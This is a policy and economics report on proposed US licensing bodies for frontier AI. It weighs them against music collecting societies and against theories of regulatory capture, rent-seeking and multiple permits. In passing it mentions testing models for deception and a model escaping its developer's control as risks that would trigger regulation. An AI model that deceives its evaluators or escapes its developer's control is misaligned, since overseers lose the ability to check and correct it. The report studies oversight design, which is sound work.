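# A single licensing body for advanced AI: capture, rent-seeking and opacity, and the record of music collecting societies

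## Proposals for one AI licensing body, and how collecting societies work

A licensing body for artificial intelligence would have to approve an advanced AI model before a company could develop or release it. No American statute has created such a body, but since 2023 heads of AI companies, members of Congress and officials of the Trump administration have proposed versions of one. The proposals nearly always cover frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Regulators already have this power over medicines and airliners, which raises the same question of who keeps a body honest when everyone needs its approval.

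One danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator is steered to serve the industry it regulates, or another narrow group, instead of the public. A company that wrote its own test would have captured the regulator, and so would a White House that approved models faster for friendly companies than for others. Rent-seeking is spending resources to gain income from a privilege or restriction without producing anything of value, as when a company lobbies for a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Opacity means that outsiders cannot see an institution's rules, reasons, data or use of money. It also hides capture and rent-seeking, because outsiders who cannot see a regulator's reasons cannot tell a favour from a technical judgment. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards when they asked the administration how it judged the national security risk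 of new models, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

Frontier AI has no licensing body old enough to study, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Music has an unusually long record. For more than a century, bars, broadcasters and concert halls have needed permission from collecting societies to play music. These organisations license the rights of many songwriters together, collect the fees and pay them out. Governments have sued them, judges have set their prices, and investigators have examined their accounts more than once.

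### What the AI companies have proposed

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would form a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke licences, and he would add safety standards and independent audits. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman answered that he loved his current job, and when Kennedy asked whether anyone else was qualified, he offered to send recommendations. The exchange was friendly, but it raised the problem of capture, because many of the people who know enough to staff such a body work for the companies it would license, or used to.

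The idea returned to prominence in the summer of 2026, after the government held up new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a settled procedure. The Center for American Progress saw in these episodes a practice of government approval for public releases. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that within five weeks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models. The three executives disagreed about who should make the final decision.

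In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks the United States to set up an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules under government supervision and is usually funded by its industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Industry would also provide most of the AI body's money, because Hassabis wants it to have first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

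At first, companies would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be deployed in the US market. A certification is only a finding that a model or company meets a standard, but this requirement would turn it into a licence. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside members from industry, government and open-source projects. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

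An independent majority is a safeguard, but other parts of the plan could weaken it. The body would choose the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", and so would decide whom it regulates. It would write its first tests in consultation with the labs. Hassabis wants it to develop its own secret tests later, because a lab that knows the questions can fit its model to them. He also allows for the body to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger grows. Competitors who agree through a common organisation to limit their output usually face antitrust problems. Collecting societies are also combinations of competitors, and they have faced such problems for most of their history.

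Hassabis does not specify a route of appeal. A broker disciplined by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. A new body could copy this arrangement, but its rules would have to provide for appeals and set short deadlines, because a year-long appeal is of little use to a company whose model is out of date in months.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios, the agency could block releases from its first day, with no voluntary phase. Amodei went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adding proposals that include compulsory risk assessments, evaluators who work inside the labs, a government power to stop training that looks too risky, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor.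 Control over training would begin long before release and cover work that outsiders never see.

The bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress is more modest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine the labs periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could pay these evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. That condition removes the most direct incentive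 to please the labs, but evaluators would still have an incentive to please them in the hope of being hired again.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft a set of sensible policies that the company had been advocating since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, read it as a victory of business interests over safety, and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. A high threshold does have an advantage, because officials can hardly use a power that applies only to imminent mass harm to extract favours from companies. But it also leaves them little else they can use the power for.

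Altman's newer plan, according to Axios, is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A US-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Appeals would be difficult because international organisations are usually outside the reach of national courts.

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop an administration proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven hacking, and AI companies wanted something more predictable than sudden orders from Washington, so the plan would give both industries a larger part in setting the standards. Its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were undecided. Officials sped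 up their work after Moonshot, a Chinese company, unveiled a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. But David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, responded to the model by blaming the push for government approval, among other things, for slowing America down.

A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation then circulated within the administration. It was the only plan for a FINRA for AI that came close to being signed by a president, but it had stalled by August, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

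Critics have two complaints about the companies' enthusiasm. The first is that, as Axios points out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it harder to get through. Hassabis partly answers this by exempting every model below the frontier, which protects a small company until it becomes good enough to compete. The second complaint is about who writes the rules. In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate to have the government set binding standards, rather than AI companies, and to make audits compulsory and independent. A FINRA for AI would meet their demand for government standards only if its federal supervisor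 kept real control of them.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills under consideration by early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a company might have to meet California's requirements as well as the federal regulator's.

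Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only full licensing scheme among the three proposals, and would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. These are private bodies that check models and companies against a standard. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed on social media by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. He was also drawn to the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

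The FRONTIER Act has changed repeatedly. Under a June draft, a private verifier that found a product too dangerous could only raise the alarm, and a state or federal attorney general would then have to ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the draft. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put his name to the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That version would let the Secretary of Commerce, rather than a court, suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a model in the face of imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

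Under July's version, an Under Secretary of Commerce would also license and oversee the verifiers, and violations would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, restrictions and risks, but could black out passages to protect trade secrets or security. That exception is sensible, but it would also make the reports less transparent. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues rank it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

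The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on December 2, according to the date on Targeted News Service's copy of their announcement. The draft relies least on private testers. Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force, a delay they consider its biggest problem.

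Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the draft's only Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties, emergency powers for serious and immediate danger, and due process for the companies.

Licensing and a power to block differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until an official approves it, while under FRONTIER the developer can release it unless an official intervenes. An official who can refuse a licence by not acting on the application can trade approval for favours, and the applicant's rivals have a reason to encourage delay. Where release is the default, inaction favours the developer, so a company that wants to influence the regulator needs only to keep it slow or underfunded.

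In *Check Before Launch*, the centrist think tank Third Way judges CAISI's current budget of $15 million too small for systematic assessment of models. It would accept either CAISI or private verifiers as the vetting body, but holds that both routes need a properly funded CAISI. The columnist in the Washington Examiner argued for private verifiers on different grounds, that the necessary tests do not exist yet. That is a fair argument for having several organisations try to develop them, but it does not settle who should pay those organisations, a question Hashim and colleagues leave out of their comparison. FINRA, which is funded largely by fees from the brokers it polices, is an obvious case for examining how industry money affects an inspector.

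Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, even if the agency's own statute doesn't provide for appeals. In the table, "by default" refers to this rule and to Congress's ordinary practice of approving an agency's funding.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | What it can refuse | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
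| Altman, 2023 | New federal agency | Left open | A licence for any effort above a set scale of capabilities | Federal courts, by default |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Standards body under federal oversight | Mostly industry | Deployment in the US market, after a voluntary phase | Left open |
| Amodei, 2026 | Federal agency | Congress, by default | Release and, since November, risky training | Federal courts, by default |
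| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department, with outside evaluators | Labs may pay the evaluators | Release or use, at imminent risk of mass harm | Federal courts, by default |
| Altman, 2026 | US-led international forum | Axios names no payer | Certification, and with it access to models and markets | Axios names no route |
| Treasury-backed plan | Independent regulator under the SEC | Undecided in July 2026 | Undecided in July 2026 | The SEC, if the plan follows FINRA |
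| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, with private verifiers | Congress for the regulator, by default | Any release without approval | Federal courts, by default |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce regulator, with private verifiers | Congress for the regulator, by default | Dangerous models | Federal courts, by default |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators | Congress, by default | Unacceptably dangerous models; growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Federal courts, by default |

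### From a bar's fee to a songwriter

An American bar might play a playlist on weekdays and host a band on Fridays. Copyright law gives a song's owner the right to control its public performance, which includes performance in a bar. The bar's owner could in principle write to the owners of every song on the playlist and agree a price with each, but nobody does this, because the band may not know on Thursday what it will play on Friday, and many songs have several writers.

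So the bar buys a blanket licence, which covers every work that a collecting society represents for a single fee. The two largest American societies are ASCAP (the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers), founded in 1914, and BMI (Broadcast Music, Inc.), founded in 1939. Americans call such societies performing rights organisations. Each of the two controls many millions of works. The fee depends on factors such as how many people the room holds, whether the music is live, and how many nights a week the bar has music, but not on which songs it plays. A bar that refuses to pay risks a lawsuit, with damages that normally start at $750 per song and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

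Suppose the bar pays one society $1,000 a year. The society first deducts its running costs. If these are a tenth of revenue, about what ASCAP has reported for itself, $900 remains. The society then divides the money among its members, a step called distribution. It has no list of what this bar played, and for many bars, making one would cost more than the fee. It therefore pools the $900 with money from other venues and divides the pool largely according to performances it can count, such as those on radio.

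If one song earns one credit in every 100,000 in that pool, its share of the bar's money is nine-tenths of a cent. By custom, half goes to the song's writers and half to its publisher, the company that manages the copyright. If there are two writers, each gets a little under a quarter of a cent. With 100,000 bars of the same size, each writer gets $225. The singer on the recording gets nothing from this fee unless they also wrote the song.

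The method costs little and is probably accurate enough for hits, but it serves local songwriters badly when a bar band plays their songs every week and radio stations never do. ASCAP and BMI now let performing members submit their set lists, which helps those who know about the option and use it. Even so, neither the bar nor the songwriter can easily check how the bar's fee is turned into royalties. The bar does have some protection on price. ASCAP and BMI have been bound since 1941 by consent decrees, which are court orders that settled government antitrust suits on agreed terms. If the bar and the society cannot agree on a fee, a federal court, known as a rate court, sets a reasonable one.

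### How far the comparison goes

A collecting society is a chokepoint, an institution that everyone in a market must go through, and a mandatory AI licensing body would be one too. But the AI body would be easier to get around. A lab could keep using an unapproved model internally, unless the law covered internal use, as the SAFE draft would. A foreign developer could publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, for anyone to download. Hassabis would apply the framework to frontier models from every country, but a rule about the US market would do little to control a file that is already on people's computers.

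Both kinds of institution depend on information from the industry. Collecting societies need broadcasters' records of what they played and members' statements of who wrote what. An AI body would need the models, the labs' reports of accidents and, at least at first, the labs' help in designing tests. A collecting society usually knows more than the people it deals with, because it holds the catalogue and the payment data, but an AI body would know less than the companies it judged. Opacity could therefore arise both between the labs and the body and between the body and the public.

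Replacing either institution is hard. A new collecting society has to sign up songwriters, and a bar still needs the old society's licence as long as that society holds songs the bar wants. Broadcasters founded BMI because they resented ASCAP's prices, and they ended up paying both. A dissatisfied government could abolish an AI licensing body by statute, but while new models kept arriving, the successor would have to hire from the same small group of experts, build new secret tests and persuade the labs to trust it with their most valuable files.

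Some parts of a collecting society also have no counterpart in an AI licensing body. An AI body would spend the fees it collected on its own work, so it would have no royalties to misdirect, and any trouble over money would show up in its budget, salaries and contracts with verifiers. ASCAP belongs to the songwriters and publishers whose rights it sells, and the bars that pay for licenses don't help to run it. Under an industry-funded scheme, the labs would pay for permission and might also sit on the board.

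The plainest difference is that an AI licensing body would judge danger, while a collecting society sells access to songs. ASCAP and BMI have to license any bar that will pay a reasonable fee, and a court that finds the fee too high can lower it and order an adjustment for the past. An AI body would be pointless if it could never refuse a licence, and no later adjustment could undo the harm if it approved a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. The record of collecting societies therefore offers a good deal of evidence about fees, bookkeeping and complaints, but almost none about whether experts can recognise a dangerous model. Judging danger also makes court review harder. A judge in a music case can compare the disputed fee with what other bars pay, but a judge reviewing a refusal to license a model would have to weigh a harm that the refusal, if correct, had prevented.

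## Economic theory: one gatekeeper or several

A court can correct a regulator only in the cases that someone brings to it. Economists who study regulation start before any case arises, by asking who gains from a regulator's decisions and what those people would pay to influence them. Their models depend little on the technology being regulated, so they are easy to extend from oil or trucking to artificial intelligence, even where their assumptions don't hold.

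### Why an industry can outbid the public

Modern capture theory goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler asked why industries with political influence so often seek rules from the government instead of money. For example, quotas on imported oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the oil industry just as well. Stigler argued that existing refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer.

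He therefore expected any industry with enough influence to seek control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Interstate trucking companies needed a federal certificate, and regulators received more than 5,000 applications for new ones a year. Yet the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

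Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses so little. If a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings ten companies $50 million each, the public loses twice what the companies gain. But most people value an evening at more than $10, so they won't spend one studying the rule, and their vote also has to reflect their views on taxes, schools and war. Each company can pay for a lobbying office with a fraction of its gain, and can offer a political party the two things Stigler thought it needs, votes and resources. A legislator who turns down such industries therefore faces their determined opposition and gains few votes in return.

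Politicians can also start the trade in favours. Stigler reasoned that competition between parties holds down the price of favours, but that a party secure in power would invite requests for protection and charge more for granting them. Such a party could use an AI licensing body to collect payments from the labs.

Stigler thought there were limits to what an industry could get from government. Politics gives small companies more weight than the market does. Under the first oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Organised customers can also resist. Veterinarians sell much of their work to livestock farmers, and Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock for their rural population licensed veterinarians later than other states. By the same logic, a handful of frontier labs could easily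 organise to shape a licensing law, but so could the banks and software companies that buy from them, if the law threatened to raise prices.

Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model in 1976 and amended it. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the regulator in Peltzman's version looks for political support from consumers as well as from the industry, and so gives neither side all it wants. Suppose, for example, that a product costs nothing to make and the number of buyers is 120 minus its price in dollars. A monopolist would charge $60, sell to 60 buyers and earn $3,600. If the regulator caps the price at $55, five more people buy and buyers as a group are better off by about $312, while the company loses only $25, so the regulator pleases many voters at almost no cost to the industry.

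Each further cut costs the industry more than the last. Lowering the price from $5 to nothing would take $575 from the company and give buyers only slightly more. A regulator that gives the industry's dollars more weight, because the industry is better organised, will stop somewhere in between. Where it stops depends on how closely voters are watching. After a frightening accident, an AI licensing body might be hard to capture on whether to test models at all, but still easy to capture on the score a model needs to pass.

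Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) observes that the demand for regulation is sometimes public-spirited and sometimes comes from companies that want to cripple their competitors. The two can coincide, as when a test catches dangerous models but is so expensive that only the largest labs can afford it. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for assuming that an industry's interests and the public's must conflict. A request for licensing from OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about whether the licence would be good for anyone else.

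### What a regulator can keep to itself

Stigler also made little distinction between legislators and the officials who work for them. The model in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) centres on that distinction. In the model, Congress wants to serve the public but depends for information on an agency that can withhold some of it.

In the model, a monopoly knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress does not. Because Congress pays the company's costs, an efficient company can profit by pretending to be inefficient and working less hard. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of whether the company is efficient. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and report that the search failed. An efficient company would pay the agency to do this, up to the full amount it stands to gain.

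A company can reward officials without bribing them. Laffont and Tirole consider bribes possible but uncommon, and think the hope of a later job with the company or its law firm is far more pervasive. Friendships matter too. A company can also refrain from criticising the agency in public, or give money to the politicians who oversee it. Experts are scarce, AI evaluators especially, and an agency that bars its staff from taking industry jobs afterwards will find it harder to hire them.

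These are wasteful ways of rewarding someone, so a company may have to spend more than a dollar to give an official a dollar's worth of benefit. If silence is worth *G* to the company, and each dollar of benefit costs it 1 + *λ* dollars, then Congress must reward the agency for disclosure by at least *G*/(1 + *λ*). For example, if silence is worth $100 million and each dollar of benefit costs the company $2, Congress has to make disclosure worth at least $50 million to the agency. If Congress can reduce the company's gain from silence to $20 million, $10 million is enough.

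Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should reduce what a company can gain by capturing its regulator. In their model, Congress does this by giving an apparently inefficient company weaker incentives to cut costs, so that an efficient company gains less by posing as inefficient. This makes production more expensive, so the threat of capture costs the public money even if no official ever takes a favour.

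An AI licensing body might hide a test result showing that a model helped plan a biological attack. Which companies would have a reason to bribe the body depends on how the law treats an inconclusive test. If a lab may release its model unless the body finds a danger, the lab gains when the body hides a bad result. If the lab needs positive proof of safety, hiding a good result hurts the lab and helps its rivals.

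Laffont and Tirole have a similar case, in which local residents want a polluting plant to produce less. The residents gain when the agency hides evidence that would have led Congress to approve more output, and the company gains when the agency hides evidence of low costs. The two pressures add up because both groups want Congress uninformed. In this model, groups influence the agency by rewarding it for hiding evidence, so consumers who want more output have no influence, because they want the evidence disclosed. But the company and the residents may no longer be allied if Congress can close the plant. An AI licensing body would have the equivalent power, so rival pressures on it might partly offset each other.

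### What companies spend to win a privilege

Before Gordon Tullock's work in 1967, economists usually counted only part of the loss a monopoly causes society. In the example with 120 possible buyers, the monopolist's price of $60 keeps 60 people from buying something that costs nothing to make. They lose benefits worth $1,800, which economists call the Harberger triangle because of its shape on a graph. Economists saw the monopolist's $3,600 profit as a transfer from buyers to the owner, so they didn't count it as a loss. Tullock objected that companies would spend money on politics to become that owner. If competing for the monopoly uses up the whole profit, the profit also counts as a loss, according to the introduction to *The Rent-Seeking Society*, a volume of Tullock's papers. The total loss would then be $5,400.

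Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking in a 1974 article about import licences. She estimated that rents from government regulation were 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were 15 percent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968, according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*. Krueger measured what the licences were worth, which is an upper limit on what people spent to get them, though people often quote such figures as the amount wasted. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) makes this correction, but attributes the 7.3 percent to Turkey.

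How close spending comes to that limit depends on the contest. Tullock later modelled one as a lottery in which a company's chance of winning equals its share of everything spent. If a company spends *x*, its rivals together spend *y*, and the privilege is worth *V*, the company can expect to gain

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

It will raise its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. If *n* identical companies all do this, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

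Suppose five AI companies compete for a privilege worth $10 billion. Each spends 10 × 4/25, or $1.6 billion, for a total of $8 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $2 billion on average, so its expected gain after spending is $400 million. All five would do better if they each cut their spending to $160 million, since their odds would stay the same. But if four did so and the fifth kept spending $1.6 billion, its chance of winning would rise from 20 to 71 percent. Two companies would together spend half the value of the prize, and twenty would together spend 95 percent.

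Total spending depends on the rules of the contest. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, by Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, notes that in Tullock's original formulation and its early extensions, companies spend a full dollar to capture a dollar. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, by Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, studies a contest that the biggest spender always wins. On average, the companies' combined spending does not exceed the prize, because they would otherwise do better to stay out. But they vary their bids so that rivals cannot predict them, and their combined spending exceeds the prize in 44 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the number of companies.

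An AI licence would start such a contest only if it were scarce, or if companies could shape its terms to exclude others. If every safe model can get one, there is no single prize to fight over. How companies spend the money also matters. Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists hiring lawyers and bribing judges or politicians among the ways to compete. If a lab can win only by making its model safer, the public gets safer models for the $8 billion. So the waste depends largely on whether it is cheaper for a lab to improve its chances by improving its model or by influencing the people who write the test.

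### Needing every permit, or only one

Whether breaking up a licensing body benefits applicants depends on how many of the new bodies they have to satisfy. Permits are complements if an applicant needs all of them, as a restaurant may need approval from both the fire department and the health department. They are substitutes if the applicant needs only one and can choose which body issues it.

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the economics of complements in 1838, using copper and zinc, the two ingredients of brass. Suppose, as in the monopoly example, that the number of permit applicants is 120 minus the total fee in dollars, and that issuing a permit costs nothing. A single issuer maximizing its income would charge $60, and 60 applicants would pay. If it charged more, it would lose more from applicants who dropped out than it would gain from those who stayed.

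Now suppose two independent issuers each control one of two required permits. They could keep the total at $60 by charging $30 apiece, which would earn each of them $1,800. But if one raises its fee to $45, the total becomes $75 and 45 applicants remain. That issuer now earns $2,025, while the other's earnings drop to $1,350. The other has the same incentive to raise its fee. Once both charge $40, for a total of $80, neither can gain by changing its fee. Only 40 applicants pay, and each issuer earns $1,600, which is $200 less than if both had stayed at $30.

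With *n* issuers, each charges 120/(*n* + 1). Six issuers charge about $17 each, for a total of about $103, and only 17 applicants are left. As the number of required permits grows, the total fee approaches $120 and the number of applications approaches zero.

With substitute permits, the outcome is the opposite. If two issuers offer equally good permits and one charges $10, the other can take all its customers by charging $9. Undercutting continues until the fee falls to the cost of issuing a permit, which is zero in this example, and all 120 applicants get one.

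| Arrangement | Fee per issuer | Total fee | Applicants who get the permits they need | Issuers' combined income | Benefits lost because applicants stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer | $60 | $60 | 60 | $3,600 | $1,800 |
| Two complementary permits | $40 | $80 | 40 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Six complementary permits | About $17 | About $103 | About 17 | About $1,760 | About $5,290 |
| Competing substitute permits | $0 | $0 | 120 | $0 | $0 |

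Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why bribery does much more damage in some countries than in others. They argued that corruption is worst under weak governments that do not control their agencies. Each agency can then demand its own bribe and ignore the effect on the others' business, like the issuer that raised its fee to $45. A strong ruler who takes bribes has a reason to keep the total down. Competition can reduce bribes further, since someone who can renew a passport at any of several offices can leave a clerk who asks for money and go to another. They also argued that corruption distorts an economy more than taxation does, because officials have to keep it secret.

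America has gone from two music collecting societies to six, and their licences are mostly complementary, because a bar needs one from each society whose songs it plays. Parisi and Depoorter's *The Market for Intellectual Property* analyses intellectual property as this kind of complementary oligopoly. AI labs could end up in the same position if several states created licensing bodies. A lab might then need a permit from each of those states as well as from the federal government, because the bills before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. Even cheap permits could be a burden, because each regulator can also ask for documents, delays or political favours, and has little reason to consider what the others are asking for.

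### When certifiers compete for customers

Substitute permits are the best arrangement in the table on fees alone, but the most dangerous for safety. Once fees have fallen to cost, certifiers have to attract labs with something else, and labs want quick and favourable answers.

Suppose testing takes eight weeks and every week of delay costs a lab $20 million in sales. A certifier that finishes in six weeks saves the lab $40 million, probably far more than any difference in fees. Other certifiers will have to speed up or lose the lab's business. They can do so without taking bribes or falsifying results, by dropping the slowest tests or settling doubtful cases in the customer's favour. In most markets, sellers are discouraged from cutting quality because the buyer suffers. A lab, however, benefits from a lenient certificate, while the risk falls mainly on other people.

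Letting labs choose their certifier is risky even if every certifier is strict and honest. Suppose each of six certifiers wrongly approves one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. A lab that needs only one approval and can try all six will get a dangerous model through 47 percent of the time. If it needs all six approvals, the chance is one in a million. But if each certifier also wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, requiring all six approvals means only 53 percent of safe models will pass. In practice, certifiers that use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

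A lab may still pay extra for a stricter certificate if insurers or business customers trust it more. That incentive weakens when the law accepts every certificate equally, because a lenient one gives the same access to the market. The government could keep several certifiers and prevent labs from shopping around by assigning a certifier to each lab. Researchers have run experiments in other industries to test how much inspectors favor the companies that pay them.

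### The case for a single collecting society

Economists call an activity a natural monopoly when one organisation can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Besen and Kirby (1989), in *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property*, explain why copyright owners pool their rights. A single performance of a song is often worth less than the cost of finding the user and collecting the fee. Owners can make enforcement worthwhile only by sharing that cost, much of which stays the same however many songs it covers. If listening to the country's radio stations costs $10 million a year, two societies that each do it will spend $20 million to gather the same information.

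Besen and Kirby developed the argument with Steven Salop in a 1992 article. They did not think monopoly was inevitable, and argued that several societies might compete where administrative costs were small. Watt (2015) finds that, besides sharing costs, managing a society's songs as one repertory brings substantial gains in the contracts among its members and in those between the society and music users. Priest (2021), in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, sets the savings from pooling against the long-standing worry that whoever controls all the songs can charge a monopoly price.

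Ariel Katz challenges the natural-monopoly argument in *The Potential Demise of Another Natural Monopoly* (2005), which questions whether licensing, monitoring and enforcement have to go through one collective. In a sequel with the same main title, Katz (2006) argues that digital technology has lowered many of the costs that once justified collective licensing. A streaming service, for example, has an exact record of the songs it has played. Towse and Handke, in *Regulating Copyright Collecting Societies*, doubt that technology or regulation will do much to change the tendency toward monopoly for certain rights. They add that many societies also serve as trade unions for authors, instruments of cultural policy and a form of social insurance, and it is unclear how much of this would survive competition.

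Katz's argument is most convincing for streaming and least convincing for the Friday-night band. Even where he is right about costs, breaking up a society would not necessarily lower prices. If each successor held different songs, users would need permits from all of them, so the permits would be complementary. Price competition would require the same song to be available from more than one seller, perhaps including its writer.

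An AI licensing body would also have large fixed costs, because it would need secret tests, secure computers and people able to run them. Each additional body that held a lab's unreleased model would also give thieves another place to steal it from. But duplication is more useful in safety testing than in counting radio plays, because a second team of testers may find a danger that the first one missed, while a second count of the same broadcasts adds almost nothing.

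### What the models leave open

The permit model assumes that issuers are businesses trying to maximize their income. An agency with a fixed fee and a budget from Congress has no such motive, though it may have others, such as avoiding blame. The model also assumes that issuers act separately, but two agencies could agree to return to a joint fee of $60 and both earn more. More seriously for AI, the model counts every applicant who stays away as a loss, although a safety licence is meant to keep some AI models off the market.

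Capture theory accounts for a narrow range of officials' motives. Carrigan and Coglianese note that some scholars think people also enter public service because they believe in an agency's mission. An AI evaluator who fears a catastrophe may be harder to win over than a trucking commissioner. No economic model can determine whether this fear would outweigh the prospect of a well-paid job at a lab.

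The evidence in Stigler's article was also weaker than its influence suggests. He compared states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s and found them tighter where railways ran short hauls, the traffic for which trucks competed best. This fitted his theory that railways had shaped the rules. But as Carrigan and Coglianese explain, long rail hauls may just be a sign of a thinly populated state, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain as protection of the public. Both states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler also tested his theory on occupational licensing, but he said himself that those results were not robust.

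Later events did not fit the theory well either. Within about a decade of the article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, two of Stigler's main examples of protected industries. It had also adopted new consumer and environmental rules that the industries they covered opposed. Posner had already called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising explanation in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), but he also pointed to significant weaknesses in the theory and the research behind it. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming, but concludes that regulation is only sometimes worse than the problem it addresses.

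None of this work measures how often regulators are captured. Stigler chose industries where he thought he saw capture, and Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never showed it happens regularly. To estimate how likely capture would be for a new AI licensing body, researchers would need a representative sample of regulators, including honest ones that attract little attention, and a way to tell captured decisions from those that happened to please the industry.

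## The ASCAP and BMI consent decrees since 1941

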